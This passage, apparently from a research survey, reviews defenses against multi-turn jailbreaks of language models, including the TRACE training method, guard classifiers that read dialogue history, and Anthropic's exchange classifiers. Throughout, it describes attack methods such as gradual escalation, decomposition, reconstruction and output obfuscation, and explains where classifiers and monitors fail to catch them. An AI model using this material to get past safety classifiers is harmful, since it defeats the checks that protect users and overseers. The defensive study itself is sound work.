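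He and colleagues' solution is to correct intermediate turns without refusing them. They first find out which turns mattered. For each successful attack, they remove one earlier exchange, keep the final message and check whether the model still gives a harmful answer. If it does not, the removed turn was critical to the attack. They then use a guard model to divide the turns into two groups. With C as the set of critical turns and T as the last turn, the groups are:

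- latent-risk turns: { t ∈ C : the reply at t is harmless and is not a refusal };
- direct-harm turns: { t ∈ C : the reply at t is harmful } ∪ { T }.

The preferred reply to a direct-harm turn is a refusal or a safe alternative. For a latent-risk turn, the preferred reply answers the question but restricts its intended uses and warns of possible misuse. The original reply becomes the rejected reply, y⁻, and the model trains on these pairs with the DPO loss.

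He and colleagues started with 5,000 harmful prompts, and their attacker succeeded on 4,464 of them. These conversations contained 2,528 critical turns before the final turn. After filtering, the dataset had 2,248 latent-risk turns and 4,777 direct-harm turns, or about 7,000 preference pairs.

At least 1,936 of the successful attacks (43%) had no critical turn before the end, even if no conversation had more than one. For those attacks, the method corrects only the last reply. This is consistent with Wei and colleagues' finding that attacks often work without much of their history. But the test may miss some important turns because it removes only one at a time. If two turns establish the same context, the attack can succeed when either one is removed, so neither counts as critical.

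The milder correction makes sense because these labels depend on hindsight. He and colleagues know how each conversation ended, but a deployed model has to respond before the outcome is clear. If the model wrongly treats legitimate users as a risk, a narrower answer with a warning harms them much less than a refusal would. The milder correction also limits the protection, since an attacker can ignore the warning and use the answer. How much the method helps at these turns depends on how much useful detail the narrower answer leaves out.

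### Attack styles outside the training data

Ren and colleagues tested their model on new harmful goals, and *RED QUEEN* used new conversations, but both used the same attack method that had produced their training data. Such tests show that the model has not merely memorized its examples, but they give little indication of how it would respond to a different kind of attack.

Guo and colleagues tested their trained Zephyr-7B-beta on two attack methods that had not generated its training data. ActorAttack's success rate fell from 43.5% to 12.5%, and that of the *RED QUEEN* attack fell from 57.5% to 19.5%. The training carried over to some extent, but the model may already have encountered the general approach of these attacks in training. Guo and colleagues designed their attacker's basic strategies by sorting existing multi-turn attacks into four types, and they cite both methods as earlier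 work.

More rounds of training do not remove this dependence. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their attack data still rely on hand-written templates and cannot go beyond what the initial set covers. An attacker agent can improve and vary its initial strategies, but its reward does not specifically encourage it to invent new kinds of attack. This limitation is serious if *SafeDialBench* is right that different families of attack exploit largely independent weaknesses, because a model resistant to one family may remain vulnerable to another.

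*TRACE* argues that existing fine-tuned defenses work largely by matching conversations to the attacks in their training data, which also makes them unreliable at telling sensitive but harmless conversations from real attacks. Its own comparison gives some support to the first point. Across seven attack methods, the average attack success rate was at least 31.4% against each of the six earlier defenses, including models trained on XGuard-Train and Red Queen Guard.

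Decomposition attacks are especially hard to include in this kind of training data. The pipeline requires a judge to find a harmful reply, and He and colleagues' test for critical turns also requires a harmful final answer. In a pure decomposition attack, no single reply is harmful, so the judge would find nothing to correct and would probably record the conversation as a failed attack.

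## Having the model reason about the conversation before it answers

The training methods described so far teach a model which reply to give, without teaching it to first work out where the conversation is heading. *TRACE*, by Miah, Anika, Yu and Huang, adds that step. Before each reply, the model writes an assessment of the whole conversation, which the user does not see, and commits to one of three actions: allow, caution or decline. (He and colleagues also chose the name TRACE for their method of finding and correcting critical turns, but the two projects are separate.)

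The approach also uses turns that the usual training pipeline discards. TRACE's training data has a label for every turn, including those where the reply is harmless but the conversation is moving toward harm.

### What the model writes

The assessment, which the paper calls the state, begins with a list of cues, or signs of manipulation. The model chooses from 11:

- social pressure: rapport-building, emotional pressure, claims of authority, and an academic pretext;
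- the structure of the conversation: gradual escalation, splitting a task, and approaching a subject through a related one;
- reframing: a hypothetical or fictional setting, and the claim that the request is routine;
- evasion: using the model's earlier refusals or concessions as leverage, and concealing the request in codes or euphemisms.

A sensitive topic alone is not a cue. An academic purpose is a cue only if it makes an otherwise worrying request look acceptable.

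Next, the model makes the best case it can for a benign reading of the user's intent and for an adversarial one, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. It then gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5, which determines the action:

| Risk score | State of the conversation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | benign | allow: answer fully |
| 2 | sensitive but benign | allow: answer fully |
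| 3 | heading toward harm, though a natural answer to the current message would be harmless | caution: give general information without operational detail |
| 4 | a disguised request whose natural answer would be harmful | decline |
| 5 | openly harmful | decline |

In one of the paper's examples, an attacker wanted an ad persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The conversation began with a school project on cleaning products and, by the fourth message, had become a request for an ad that would make a product's scent or flavor appeal to children. The model answered the first three messages in full. At the fourth, it noted gradual escalation and an academic pretext, rated the benign reading 4 and the adversarial reading 7, set the risk score at 4, and declined.

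The boundary between 3 and 4 depends on whether answering the current message would itself produce harmful content. This limits what TRACE can do about decomposition attacks, even within one session. In the phishing case, each of the three requests has a harmless answer, so a model that recognized the pattern would normally stop at 3 and give more general help. It would reach 5 only if the conversation left no real doubt about the user's intent.

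The model also assesses the conversation from scratch at each turn. Its input includes the earlier messages and answers, but not the states it wrote before each answer.

### Why the model scores two readings

A model that reasons about a request can settle on an interpretation too early and spend the rest of its reasoning justifying it. It may refuse because the topic is sensitive, or comply because the wording is innocent. Miah and colleagues base their remedy on the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method the CIA published for intelligence analysts. Analysts using it write down all the plausible explanations and weigh the evidence against each.

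The two scores are independent and do not have to add up to a fixed total. This separates a conversation with strong evidence for both readings (7 and 7) from one with little evidence for either (2 and 2), whereas a single ratio would be 1 in both cases.

The benign score matters most when the adversarial reading is moderately plausible. Among turns with an adversarial score of 5 or 6, the trained model mostly declined requests with a low benign score and mostly allowed those with a high one. A composer's request for a melody for an erotic film had a benign score of 8 and an adversarial score of 3, and the model answered it. STAIR, an earlier method that trains models to reason about single prompts, refused the same request because of its association with adult content.

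This pattern does not prove that the second reading improves decisions. No formula connects the two readings to the risk score, and the same model generates all three numbers, so the readings could follow from a decision it has already reached. The experiments do not include a direct test, which would compare this model with a version trained with only the adversarial reading.

### Data and supervised fine-tuning

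The researchers ran five existing attack methods against three models to produce the 4,000 adversarial conversations. The attacks used 300 harmful goals from two public benchmarks, with 180 for training and validation and 120 for the final tests. The 2,400 benign dialogues came from public collections, and the 600 sensitive but benign conversations are the escalating ones described in the previous section. These add up to 7,000 conversations, but the paper's comparison of training sets lists only about 4,900 for TRACE. The goals held back for testing may account for some of the difference.

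A conversation of T turns becomes T training examples, each ending with a different user message. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the correct state for every example. The first training stage used 12,500 examples and the second used 5,700.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B. With c as the conversation so far, s as the state and a as the answer, the loss is

L = −log π(s, a | c) = −log π(s | c) − log π(a | c, s).

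The first term teaches the model to write the correct state, and the second to give the correct answer after that state.

In the attack conversations, the researchers replaced the original reply with a refusal only where the label was decline. Where the label was caution, they kept the attacked model's original reply, even if it was more detailed than the caution rule allows. The first stage therefore teaches the model to write "caution" without reliably showing it a cautious answer, and the second stage has to teach much of the cautious behavior.

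### The rewards

The second stage uses a variant of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. For each example, the model writes eight outputs and learns to favor those that earn more than the group's average. Three rewards contribute: R₁ for the risk score, R₂ for the cues and R₃ for the model's behavior. With a bar for the group average, an output's advantage is

A = 0.3 (R₁ − R̄₁) + 0.2 (R₂ − R̄₂) + 0.5 (R₃ − R̄₃).

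Miah and colleagues subtract each reward's average separately so that different combinations of rewards remain distinguishable. But with fixed weights and no further scaling, this gives the same result as subtracting the group's average from each output's weighted total.

R₁ depends on d, the predicted risk score minus the correct one:

- R₁ = 1 if d = 0;
- R₁ = −0.2 if d = 1, which is too cautious by one step;
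- R₁ = −0.4 if d = −1, which is too lenient by one step;
- R₁ = −1 if the error is two steps or more.

If the model predicts 3 when the correct score is 4, it receives −0.4, and the error changes the action from refusing to giving limited help. Predicting 1 instead of 2 also receives −0.4, although the action is "allow" either way. Two-step errors receive a larger penalty because they always change the action, while one-step errors change it at only two of the scale's four boundaries.

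For the cues, let C be the number that the model identified correctly, M the number it missed, H the number it invented and N the number in the correct state. If N is above zero,

R₂ = max( (C − 0.5 (M + H)) / N, −1 ).

If there are two true cues and the model finds one, misses the other, and invents one, then R₂ = (1 − 0.5 × 2) / 2 = 0. If there are no true cues, R₂ is 1 for an empty list, −0.5 for one invented cue, and −1 for two or more.

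The behavior reward has two parts:

R₃ = 0.8 R_reply + 0.2 R_match.

R_match is 1 if the action the model wrote fits its own risk score and −1 if it does not. For R_reply, a small judge model, Qwen3-8B, rates whether the reply refuses, whether it has substance and how harmful it is. The reward then depends on the correct action:

- For allow, a substantive and harmless answer earns up to 1, and a refusal or clearly harmful content earns −1. Harmless filler earns 0.
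- For caution, any harmless reply that engages with the subject earns up to 1. Borderline content earns −0.5, and a refusal or clearly harmful content earns −1.
- For decline, the reward is the average of three ratings between −1 and 1, which are highest for an outright refusal, a lack of substance and a lack of harm.

Answers that are too short lose up to 30% of a positive reward under allow and caution. Without this reduction, the model increasingly gave brief, empty replies that the judge was unlikely to rate as harmful.

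Suppose the model that predicted 3 instead of 4 also made the cue errors above, wrote "caution" and gave harmless general information. The judge's three ratings would be 0 for partial compliance, −1 for substance and 1 for harmlessness, so R_reply = 0. Because "caution" fits a score of 3, R_match = 1 and R₃ = 0.2. The weighted total is 0.3 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.02. An output with the correct score, the correct cues and a plain refusal would total 1.

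The reward for declining partly conflicts with the model's instructions, which are to offer a useful related alternative when there is one and not to begin with "I cannot". Because substantive content lowers the reward, training may favor a bare refusal. In one published example, the trained model's refusal begins with "I cannot".

### Results on known and unseen attacks

Each attack could make several attempts at each of the 120 test goals, and one success was enough. The figures are percentages of goals reached:

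| Attack | In the training data | Undefended | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | yes | 90.8 | 38.3 | 20.8 |
| Crescendo | yes | 74.2 | 40.8 | 14.2 |
| ActorAttack | yes | 45.0 | 18.3 | 4.2 |
| Chain-of-Attacks | yes | 98.3 | 39.2 | 21.7 |
| ICON | yes | 86.7 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| FITD | no | 80.8 | 35.0 | 20.0 |
| AMA | no | 48.3 | 29.2 | 19.2 |
| Average | | 74.9 | 29.0 | 14.5 |

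Average attack success was 31.4% against STAIR, the strongest of the six earlier defenses in the comparison. The same training also cut average attack success on Qwen3-8B from 77.0% to 13.8%. Both models are small, and there is no result for a larger one.

Protection was weaker against the two unseen attacks. Their average attack success fell from 64.6% to 19.6%, compared with a fall from 79.0% to 12.5% for the five attacks that supplied training data. AMA succeeded on 23 goals against TRACE, only one fewer than against STAIR. FITD is also not entirely new to TRACE, despite being absent from the training data. It works by gradual escalation, and Miah and colleagues cite the FITD paper among the sources for that cue.

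They also estimate how much harder TRACE makes an attacker's work by dividing the average effort per goal by the success rate. By this measure, each success with AMA took 3.1 times as much effort as it did against the undefended model, and each success with ICON took 122 times as much. The ICON figure rests on two successes in 120 goals. A third success, with the same average effort per goal, would have lowered it to about 81.

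### False refusals and the ablation

On two single-prompt tests of harmless requests that sound harmful, TRACE complied with an average of 93.3% of requests, compared with 93.0% for the undefended model. On benign multi-turn conversations, the model almost never reported a cue, but there is no separate result for conversations that escalate toward a sensitive but legitimate request. The 600 training conversations escalate this way, as do many of the conversations in which a real user would risk a false refusal.

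The researchers also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to measure its effect. They replaced the judge's three ratings with a single harm rating, plus a rule against refusing allowed requests, and removed the sensitive but benign conversations from the second stage. Compared with the full method, attack success rates fell sharply, to 0.8% for X-Teaming and 3.3% for Chain-of-Attacks. But refusals rose from 7.0% to 36.7% on PHTest, the larger of the two false-refusal tests. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the experiment does not separate their effects.

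The user also has to wait for the model to write the assessment before the answer begins. The assessment averaged 251 tokens per turn in benign dialogues and 521 in attacks, compared with 594 and 660 for STAIR's reasoning.

### Whether the reasoning causes the decision

The written reasoning may not be what lowers attack success in TRACE. The model's internal processing of the conversation might already determine its response, and the model might then write a state that fits. The ablation makes this harder to dismiss, since both versions wrote the same kind of state but behaved very differently.

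The rewards do little to make the answer match the state. The judge compares the reply with the correct action, regardless of which action the model wrote. If the model wrote "allow" and then refused a harmful request, it would lose reward for its state but still get full reward for the refusal. Only the supervised stage directly teaches the model to follow a state with a matching answer.

Evidence from other reasoning models gives some reason to doubt that reasoning first changes whether a model refuses. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open models that reason before they answer. A linear probe on the activations at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy of up to 88%. This alone doesn't show that the later reasoning is useless, because some requests are easy to judge. So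 Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning off after its first 20% and had the model answer several times from there. The answers rarely differed in whether they refused. Turning the reasoning off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

Ri and colleagues also tested defenses meant to encourage deliberation, including STAIR. Training Qwen3-8B with STAIR reduced its compliance with harmful prompts from 86.9% to 53.8% but raised false refusals from 6.0% to 45.3%. TRACE's own figures show no such rise, but Ri and colleagues did not test TRACE or any multi-turn conversations. A model may have more to work out in a long, ambiguous conversation than in a single prompt.

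However, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that, in one small reasoning model, the written reasoning carries part of the decision to refuse, alongside the model's internal activations. They do not claim that the reasoning faithfully explains the decision.

Two experiments would help show whether TRACE's answers depend on the state. One would train a model on the same conversations and answers without the state, and the other would alter a finished state and check whether the answer changes. The results would not affect the measured attack success rates, but a provider would need to know them before using the states to explain or review refusals.

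### Labels from another model

In both stages, the model learns to reproduce Claude's judgments. If Claude tends to treat a certain kind of legitimate request as a disguised attack, the model will probably learn to do the same, and the rewards will reinforce the mistake.

To check the labels, two graduate students assessed 200 examples under the same rules. Their agreement with each other on the action was 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their agreement with Claude was 0.82 and 0.81. Agreement on the risk score was higher, at 0.86 and 0.84, because a one-step difference in the score can lead to a different action. These are good results for this kind of task, but they measure how consistently people and Claude apply the rules, not whether the rules draw the line between caution and refusal in the right place.

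The second stage also depends on the judge, Qwen3-8B. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with the same pipeline, the judge and the model in training started as the same model, so they may have made the same mistakes about which replies are harmful.

Miah and colleagues expect the list of cues to need regular revision as new attacks appear. They also warn that an attacker who knew the cues could write messages that avoid them, or try to manipulate the state directly.

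## Separate classifiers that read the dialogue history

A provider can also have a separate guard model read the conversation. The provider can then update the guard without retraining the chat model, and an attacker who has gradually gotten the chat model to comply still has to get past the guard. But the guard can classify only the text it receives, so the provider must decide how to present the conversation to it.

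### Forms of input

A guard may receive the conversation in several forms:

| Input | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| latest message | the exact wording of the current request | all earlier messages and replies, and so their order |
| joined history | everything, in order | nothing, until the text exceeds the guard's input limit |
| summary | whatever the summarizer considers relevant | exact wording, and any order or replies that the summary leaves out |
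| list of user messages | the user's wording, in order | the model's replies |

In the phishing case, the list contains all three requests, just as the joined history does. The list is less informative when the user's messages depend on the replies. If a user writes "Now expand the second option", only the previous reply shows what that option was. The list also doesn't show whether the model refused or complied.

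A summary leaves part of the judgment to the summarizer, which might omit the password-reset email as unimportant. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* describes something similar, a compact record of the session that tracks drift in meaning, accumulated disclosures and weakening refusals.

Joining the whole history gives a classifier the most complete input, but more text does not always improve detection. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* with GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts. GradSafe adds "Sure" after the user's text and calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make that answer more likely. Harmful requests tend to call for similar changes, so GradSafe scores a text by how closely its changes match a reference computed from known harmful prompts. The researchers applied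 it to single user messages, to groups of neighboring messages and to all the messages joined together. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

On Llama 3.1 8B, with 537 human-written attacks and 2,000 real conversations, the AUC was 0.81 for single messages, 0.76 for groups of three and 0.74 for joined messages. Sheta and colleagues think harmless text dilutes the signal from the few messages closest to the harmful goal. On Qwen2.5-7B, the joined messages did best, but their AUC was only 0.59.

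None of these inputs included the model's replies. This mattered most against Crescendo, an automated attack that escalates gradually. On 149 successful attacks, the AUC was 0.50 for single messages and 0.32 for joined ones, so joined messages from attacks were usually rated safer than those from ordinary conversations. Llama Guard 3 scored below 0.2 on the same kinds of input, although Sheta and colleagues note that it is also meant to judge replies.

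### What open guard models label

Several open guard models accept a whole dialogue, but most label only the end of it. The 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 receives the conversation but is instructed to assess "ONLY THE LAST" message from the user or the model, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. It answers "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any violated categories. The default list has 14 categories, from violent crimes to abuse of code interpreters, and developers can change it. Meta trained its predecessor on both single-turn and multi-turn conversations, according to the company's *Llama Guard 3 8B*.

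Alibaba's Qwen3Guard similarly reads the dialogue context and labels the latest query or reply as safe, controversial or unsafe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes 1.19 million training samples, some labeled by people and some synthetic. To find controversial cases, the developers trained models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples and looked for samples that the models labeled differently. A provider can treat "controversial" as unsafe or as safe, depending on how strict it wants to be.

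NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard v3 accepts one or more turns and rates both the user's message and the model's response. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) says OpenAI trained the model's two versions, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, to reason from a policy that the developer supplies rather than from a fixed list of harms. They can classify full chats as well as single messages, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, so a developer could write a policy about the conversation as a whole.

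In the phishing case, a guard that reads all three requests but labels only the last may still correctly call it safe, because a request for a link violates no category. *TRACE* gives Llama Guard 3 new instructions to label a harmless-looking message unsafe if the conversation is steering toward harm. This is the right criterion, but the guard was trained mostly to judge whether the message itself violates a category.

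The software that calls the guard model can also discard the dialogue history. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page documents a wrapper that accepts one user prompt and, optionally, one reply. A developer who uses it as documented gets a judgment of a single turn, even though the underlying model can read more turns.

### A classifier that encodes messages separately

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-level classifier from the security company Zscaler, trained to label the whole conversation.

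At the lower level, a small language model reads each message separately, with a marker for who wrote it. It produces a summary vector for the message and a vector for each token. At the upper level, a four-layer transformer compares the message summaries. It also receives each message's position and author, so it can distinguish an early question from a late one. Each of its layers can also use the token vectors when the exact wording matters. The classifier then combines the results into a probability that the conversation is a jailbreak, and flags the conversation if that probability is 0.5 or above.

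The two levels are meant to save computation. In a standard transformer, every token interacts with every other. With the maximum of 24 messages of 256 tokens each, the joined history has 6,144 tokens and about 37.7 million interactions per layer. Encoding the messages separately requires 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million. The upper level adds some computation, but it processes only 25 summary vectors, one of which represents the whole conversation.

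To limit compute, the classifier reads only the latest 24 messages, or about 12 turns, and only the first 256 tokens of each. It therefore misses an open statement of intent at the start of a longer conversation and anything dangerous near the end of a long reply. When deployed, it also judges the conversation only up to the user's last message, leaving out the final reply.

On 14,038 test conversations, the classifier had a precision of 95.90% and a recall of 92.10%:

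| Classifier | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate (share of safe conversations flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level classifier | 92.1% | 95.9% | 2.8% |
| Same message encoder, with summaries averaged | 75.6% | 92.1% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 90.6% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, latest four messages | 36.2% | 88.5% | 3.4% |

The classifier therefore missed about 460 of the 5,856 attacks and wrongly flagged about 230 of the 8,182 safe conversations. The precision is high partly because 42% of the test conversations were attacks. If only one conversation in a thousand were an attack, precision would be about 3% at the same recall and false-positive rate.

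Hu and colleagues call the Llama baseline "concatenation", but it received only four messages. The comparison does not show how well a classifier trained on the complete joined history would do, which is the approach the two-level design is meant to replace. Unlike the new classifier, Claude and Llama also appear not to have been trained on the researchers' data.

The averaged version is a more useful comparison because it uses the same encoder and training data. Averaging removes the order of the messages, yet this version still found three-quarters of the attacks. A classifier can therefore detect most attacks in the benchmark without following how the conversation develops. The upper level found many of the rest and reduced false positives.

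### How the researchers built and split the benchmark

Hu and colleagues trained the classifier on 98,626 conversations, split almost evenly between attacks and safe conversations. They labeled a training conversation a jailbreak if manipulation led to harmful content in any reply. For the test benchmark, they kept each source's definition of a jailbreak, so some conversations labeled as jailbreaks may be failed attempts.

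About 81% of the safe test conversations come from four collections of ordinary chats: UltraChat, WildChat, ShareGPT and OASST2. Most of the others are generated conversations that resemble attacks but are harmless, such as discussions of security testing. The attacks include 3,211 generated conversations and 2,645 from outside datasets such as Red Queen and *SafeDialBench*. Each source in the benchmark supplies only attacks or only safe conversations.

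To separate the benchmark from the training data, Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that matched a training conversation exactly, shared its first or last user message, or began or ended with the same two or more messages. This removes copies but can leave different conversations from the same source. All four chat collections and several types of generated attack appear in both the training data and the benchmark. They call the test out of distribution, but that description would fit better if they had kept whole sources out of training.

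The benchmark is also a weak test of decomposition. One source, with 94 conversations, is specifically designed to split a harmful request into fragments. A classifier could miss all 94 and still have a recall of 98.4%, and Hu and colleagues don't report results for this source separately.

### Compressing a conversation into a list

*Defensive M2S* (Kim, January 2026) reduces the computation a guard model needs by shortening its input. It removes the assistant's replies and puts the user's messages in a list. M2S stands for "multi-turn to single-turn", a technique from attack research. Kim cites earlier work in which attack conversations compressed into one prompt were often more successful than the originals, and reasons that the compressed form must retain the evidence of harmful intent.

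Kim fine-tuned three guard models on 779 conversations, using three layouts: a hyphenated list, a numbered list, and Python code that stores each message under its own name. With the hyphenated list, Qwen3Guard's average input fell 94.6%, from 3,231 tokens to 173. Training required 169,153 tokens instead of 15.7 million, a 93-fold reduction.

Most of the training reduction does not come from compression itself. Let n be the number of turns, U the tokens in each user message and R the tokens in each reply. Kim assumes that ordinary training must first generate the replies and then train on the conversation as it stood after every turn. The costs are:

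- generating the replies: n(n + 1)U/2 + n(n − 1)R/2;
- training on every stage of the conversation: n(n + 1)(U + R)/2;
- training on one compressed list: about nU.

For ten turns with U = R = 100, these come to 10,000, 11,000 and 1,000 tokens, so the compressed method needs 21 times fewer. A single copy of the full conversation has only 2,000 tokens, so the method would save half the tokens for a developer who already had the replies and trained only on complete conversations. The saving would be greater where replies are much longer than user messages.

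The effect on recall was mostly negative. Kim tested the guards on 2,037 attacks from *SafeDialBench*, averaging three training runs with different random seeds:

| Guard model | Full conversation | Hyphens | Numbers | Python layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

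Recall rose in one of the nine combinations, Qwen3Guard with the hyphenated list, and fell in the other eight. The hyphenated and numbered lists contain the same messages in the same order, so the amount of evidence cannot explain the 60-percentage-point difference in Qwen3Guard's recall between them. Qwen3Guard may have responded strongly to the layout, or something else in the training may have differed. Kim used different random seeds for the successful combination than for the others.

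The 93.8% is also hard to interpret without a false-positive rate, which Kim does not report for *SafeDialBench*. A guard that flagged nearly every hyphenated list would have a similar recall. Kim measured false positives only for Llama Guard, on a smaller test of 102 attacks and 93 harmless conversations. With the hyphenated layout, Llama Guard found 98.0% of the attacks in that test and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the harmless conversations. With the same layout, it found only 24.1% of attacks on *SafeDialBench*, so its high recall on the smaller test did not carry over to the other dataset.

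### Recognizing the dataset instead of the intent

When attacks and harmless conversations come from different sources, a classifier can learn to tell the sources apart. For example, a classifier that could only recognize the four chat collections in Hu and colleagues' benchmark might label those conversations safe and everything else an attack. It would catch all 5,856 attacks and wrongly flag the 1,517 safe conversations from other sources, giving it 100% recall, 79% precision and an F1 score of 0.885. Claude Opus 4.7's F1 score on the same benchmark was 0.869.

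This imaginary classifier has a false-positive rate of 18.5%. Hu and colleagues' classifier has a rate of 2.8%, so it must have learned to do more than recognize the four collections. It may have learned to identify harmful intent. It could also have learned the style of the generated harmless conversations, because its training data included similar ones.

A classifier can easily recognize which dataset a prompt came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) studied about 105,000 single prompts from 18 datasets, many of which contained only harmful or only harmless prompts. A simple classifier that read features of a model's activations identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. A linear probe trained to detect malicious prompts had an AUC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. The AUC fell to 0.912 when the probe was tested on each dataset after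 training on the others.

Fomin does not claim that dataset shortcuts caused this gap. Removing 14 features identified as shortcuts barely changed the result, apparently because other features took their place. Conversations may contain even more shortcuts, since they have more text and a characteristic length and rhythm.

Classifiers can also learn to detect writing style instead of harm. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026), a detector based on word frequencies mainly learned to recognize instructional writing. One of its influential terms was "url_0", apparently left over from data preparation. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) excluded whole types of single-prompt attack from training. Detection fell most for appeals to ethics, the type least similar to the others.

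Sheta and colleagues show that unrealistic harmless data can make a detector look better than it is. Their detector, which scored three user messages at a time, had an AUC of 0.98 when the harmless conversations were 183 polished, generated chats about subjects such as cooking and travel. With real conversations from WildChat, the AUC was 0.76, as noted above. A threshold that wrongly flagged 8.7% of the generated chats flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Some of those flags may be justified, because some of the real conversations contained jailbreak text that the researchers still counted as harmless.

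Qwen3Guard's developers tried to prevent such shortcuts with pairs of prompts that have similar wording but different labels, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. A comparable pair of conversations would share a style and gradual build-up, but only one would lead to harm.

### Late harm and unequal length

A single label for the whole dialogue also does not show when the harm began. In Hu and colleagues' benchmark, 729 attacks are harmless conversations with one adversarial message inserted late. The label also covers the harmless messages that came before, so a classifier trained on such examples may associate their subject with attacks. Hu and colleagues' design allows training with a label for each message, but they did not use this option in their experiments.

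*CompanionSafe* (2026), which trains a guard for AI companions, cuts each unsafe dialogue at t*, the first reply that a judge cites as harmful. The dialogue through the previous reply becomes a safe example, and the dialogue through t* becomes an unsafe one. The two examples differ only in the final exchange, so the guard has to learn from it. But the guard also learns to treat the lead-up to harm as safe, which makes it less suitable for early warnings. The method is also a poor fit for Kim's format, because a list of user messages omits the harmful reply.

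A classifier may also use length as a shortcut. If attacks in the training data are longer than harmless conversations, the number of messages helps predict the label. The generated chats that Sheta and colleagues used mostly had two turns, so the near-perfect AUC reflects both the chats' unusual tidiness and their short length. For the comparison with real conversations, they matched the conversations' turn counts to those of the attacks.

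Hu and colleagues included 278 long harmless conversations, 3.4% of the safe part of their benchmark, to control for length, but they do not report results by length. They found that the classifier's attention to late messages was greater in attacks than in harmless conversations, by a factor of about 16 at the twenty-first message. They interpret this as a sign that the classifier detects escalation. However, if more attacks than harmless conversations in their sample reached that length, that alone would raise the average for attacks.

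A conversation's length is also a poor sign of danger. Experiments in the survey *SoK* suggest that an attack's success depends more on how deliberately the attacker organizes the request across turns than on added context or more queries. A classifier that relied on length would miss short attacks and flag a programmer who spent forty turns on a bug.

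## Anthropic's exchange classifier and its two-stage production system

Researchers tested most of the classifiers discussed so far on fixed collections of conversations. Anthropic has also run its own classifiers on customer traffic and paid outsiders to attack them. It calls them Constitutional Classifiers because it generates their training data from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what its model Claude may and may not help with. For example, Claude may help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled substances under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

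The first generation (2025) used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it increased computing costs by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. In a program that paid people to break the system, participants found one universal jailbreak, an attack strategy that works on most prohibited questions in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents the second generation and the two intermediate versions that led to it.

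### What separate classifiers miss

Neither of the original classifiers read the question and the answer together. Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that exploited this. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters fragments of a harmful request through a long, otherwise harmless input, and the model reassembles them in its reply. The fragments are hard to recognize in the input but often become conspicuous once reassembled.

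In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, for instance by using harmless-sounding names for dangerous substances. The user's message explains what the names mean, but the output classifier does not receive that message. Some disguises, such as standard text encodings, can be recognized from the output alone, but others make sense only when the input and output are read together.

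A reconstruction attack resembles a decomposition attack, except that the model rather than the attacker combines the parts, so a classifier can read the result.

These disguises also make the model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore receive a poor answer. Cunningham and colleagues are not much reassured by this, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces the model's performance less.

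### The exchange classifier

The researchers therefore replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads both sides. Let c be the text that comes before the reply, and y₁, …, yₜ the first t tokens of the reply. The three kinds of classifier differ in what they score:

- an input classifier scores c, before the reply begins;
- an output classifier scores y₁, …, yₜ as the reply grows;
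- an exchange classifier first scores c, then scores c and y₁, …, yₜ together as the reply grows.

The exchange classifier checks new tokens in batches while the model writes them, and a single flag blocks the rest of the reply. The service stores the computation for earlier text, so the classifier does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for every batch.

Cunningham and colleagues built the exchange classifier without training a new classifier, by giving the reply as well as the prompt to their input classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5. This system used about 50% more compute than the two separate classifiers because the original output classifier was a smaller model than Haiku.

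### A cheaper classifier in front

To reduce the compute required, the researchers built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first can flag many harmless exchanges without causing refusals, because its flags only trigger a check by the second.

The first stage was an internal model about a third the size and cost of the second, which was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The first stage passed about 10% of traffic to the second. Together they cost about 43% as much as running the larger classifier on all traffic (0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43), and the first stage accounts for 77% of that cost.

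The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but the cascade accounted for only part of the saving. The updated second-stage classifier, with improvements in how the service ran it, used three times less compute even on its own.

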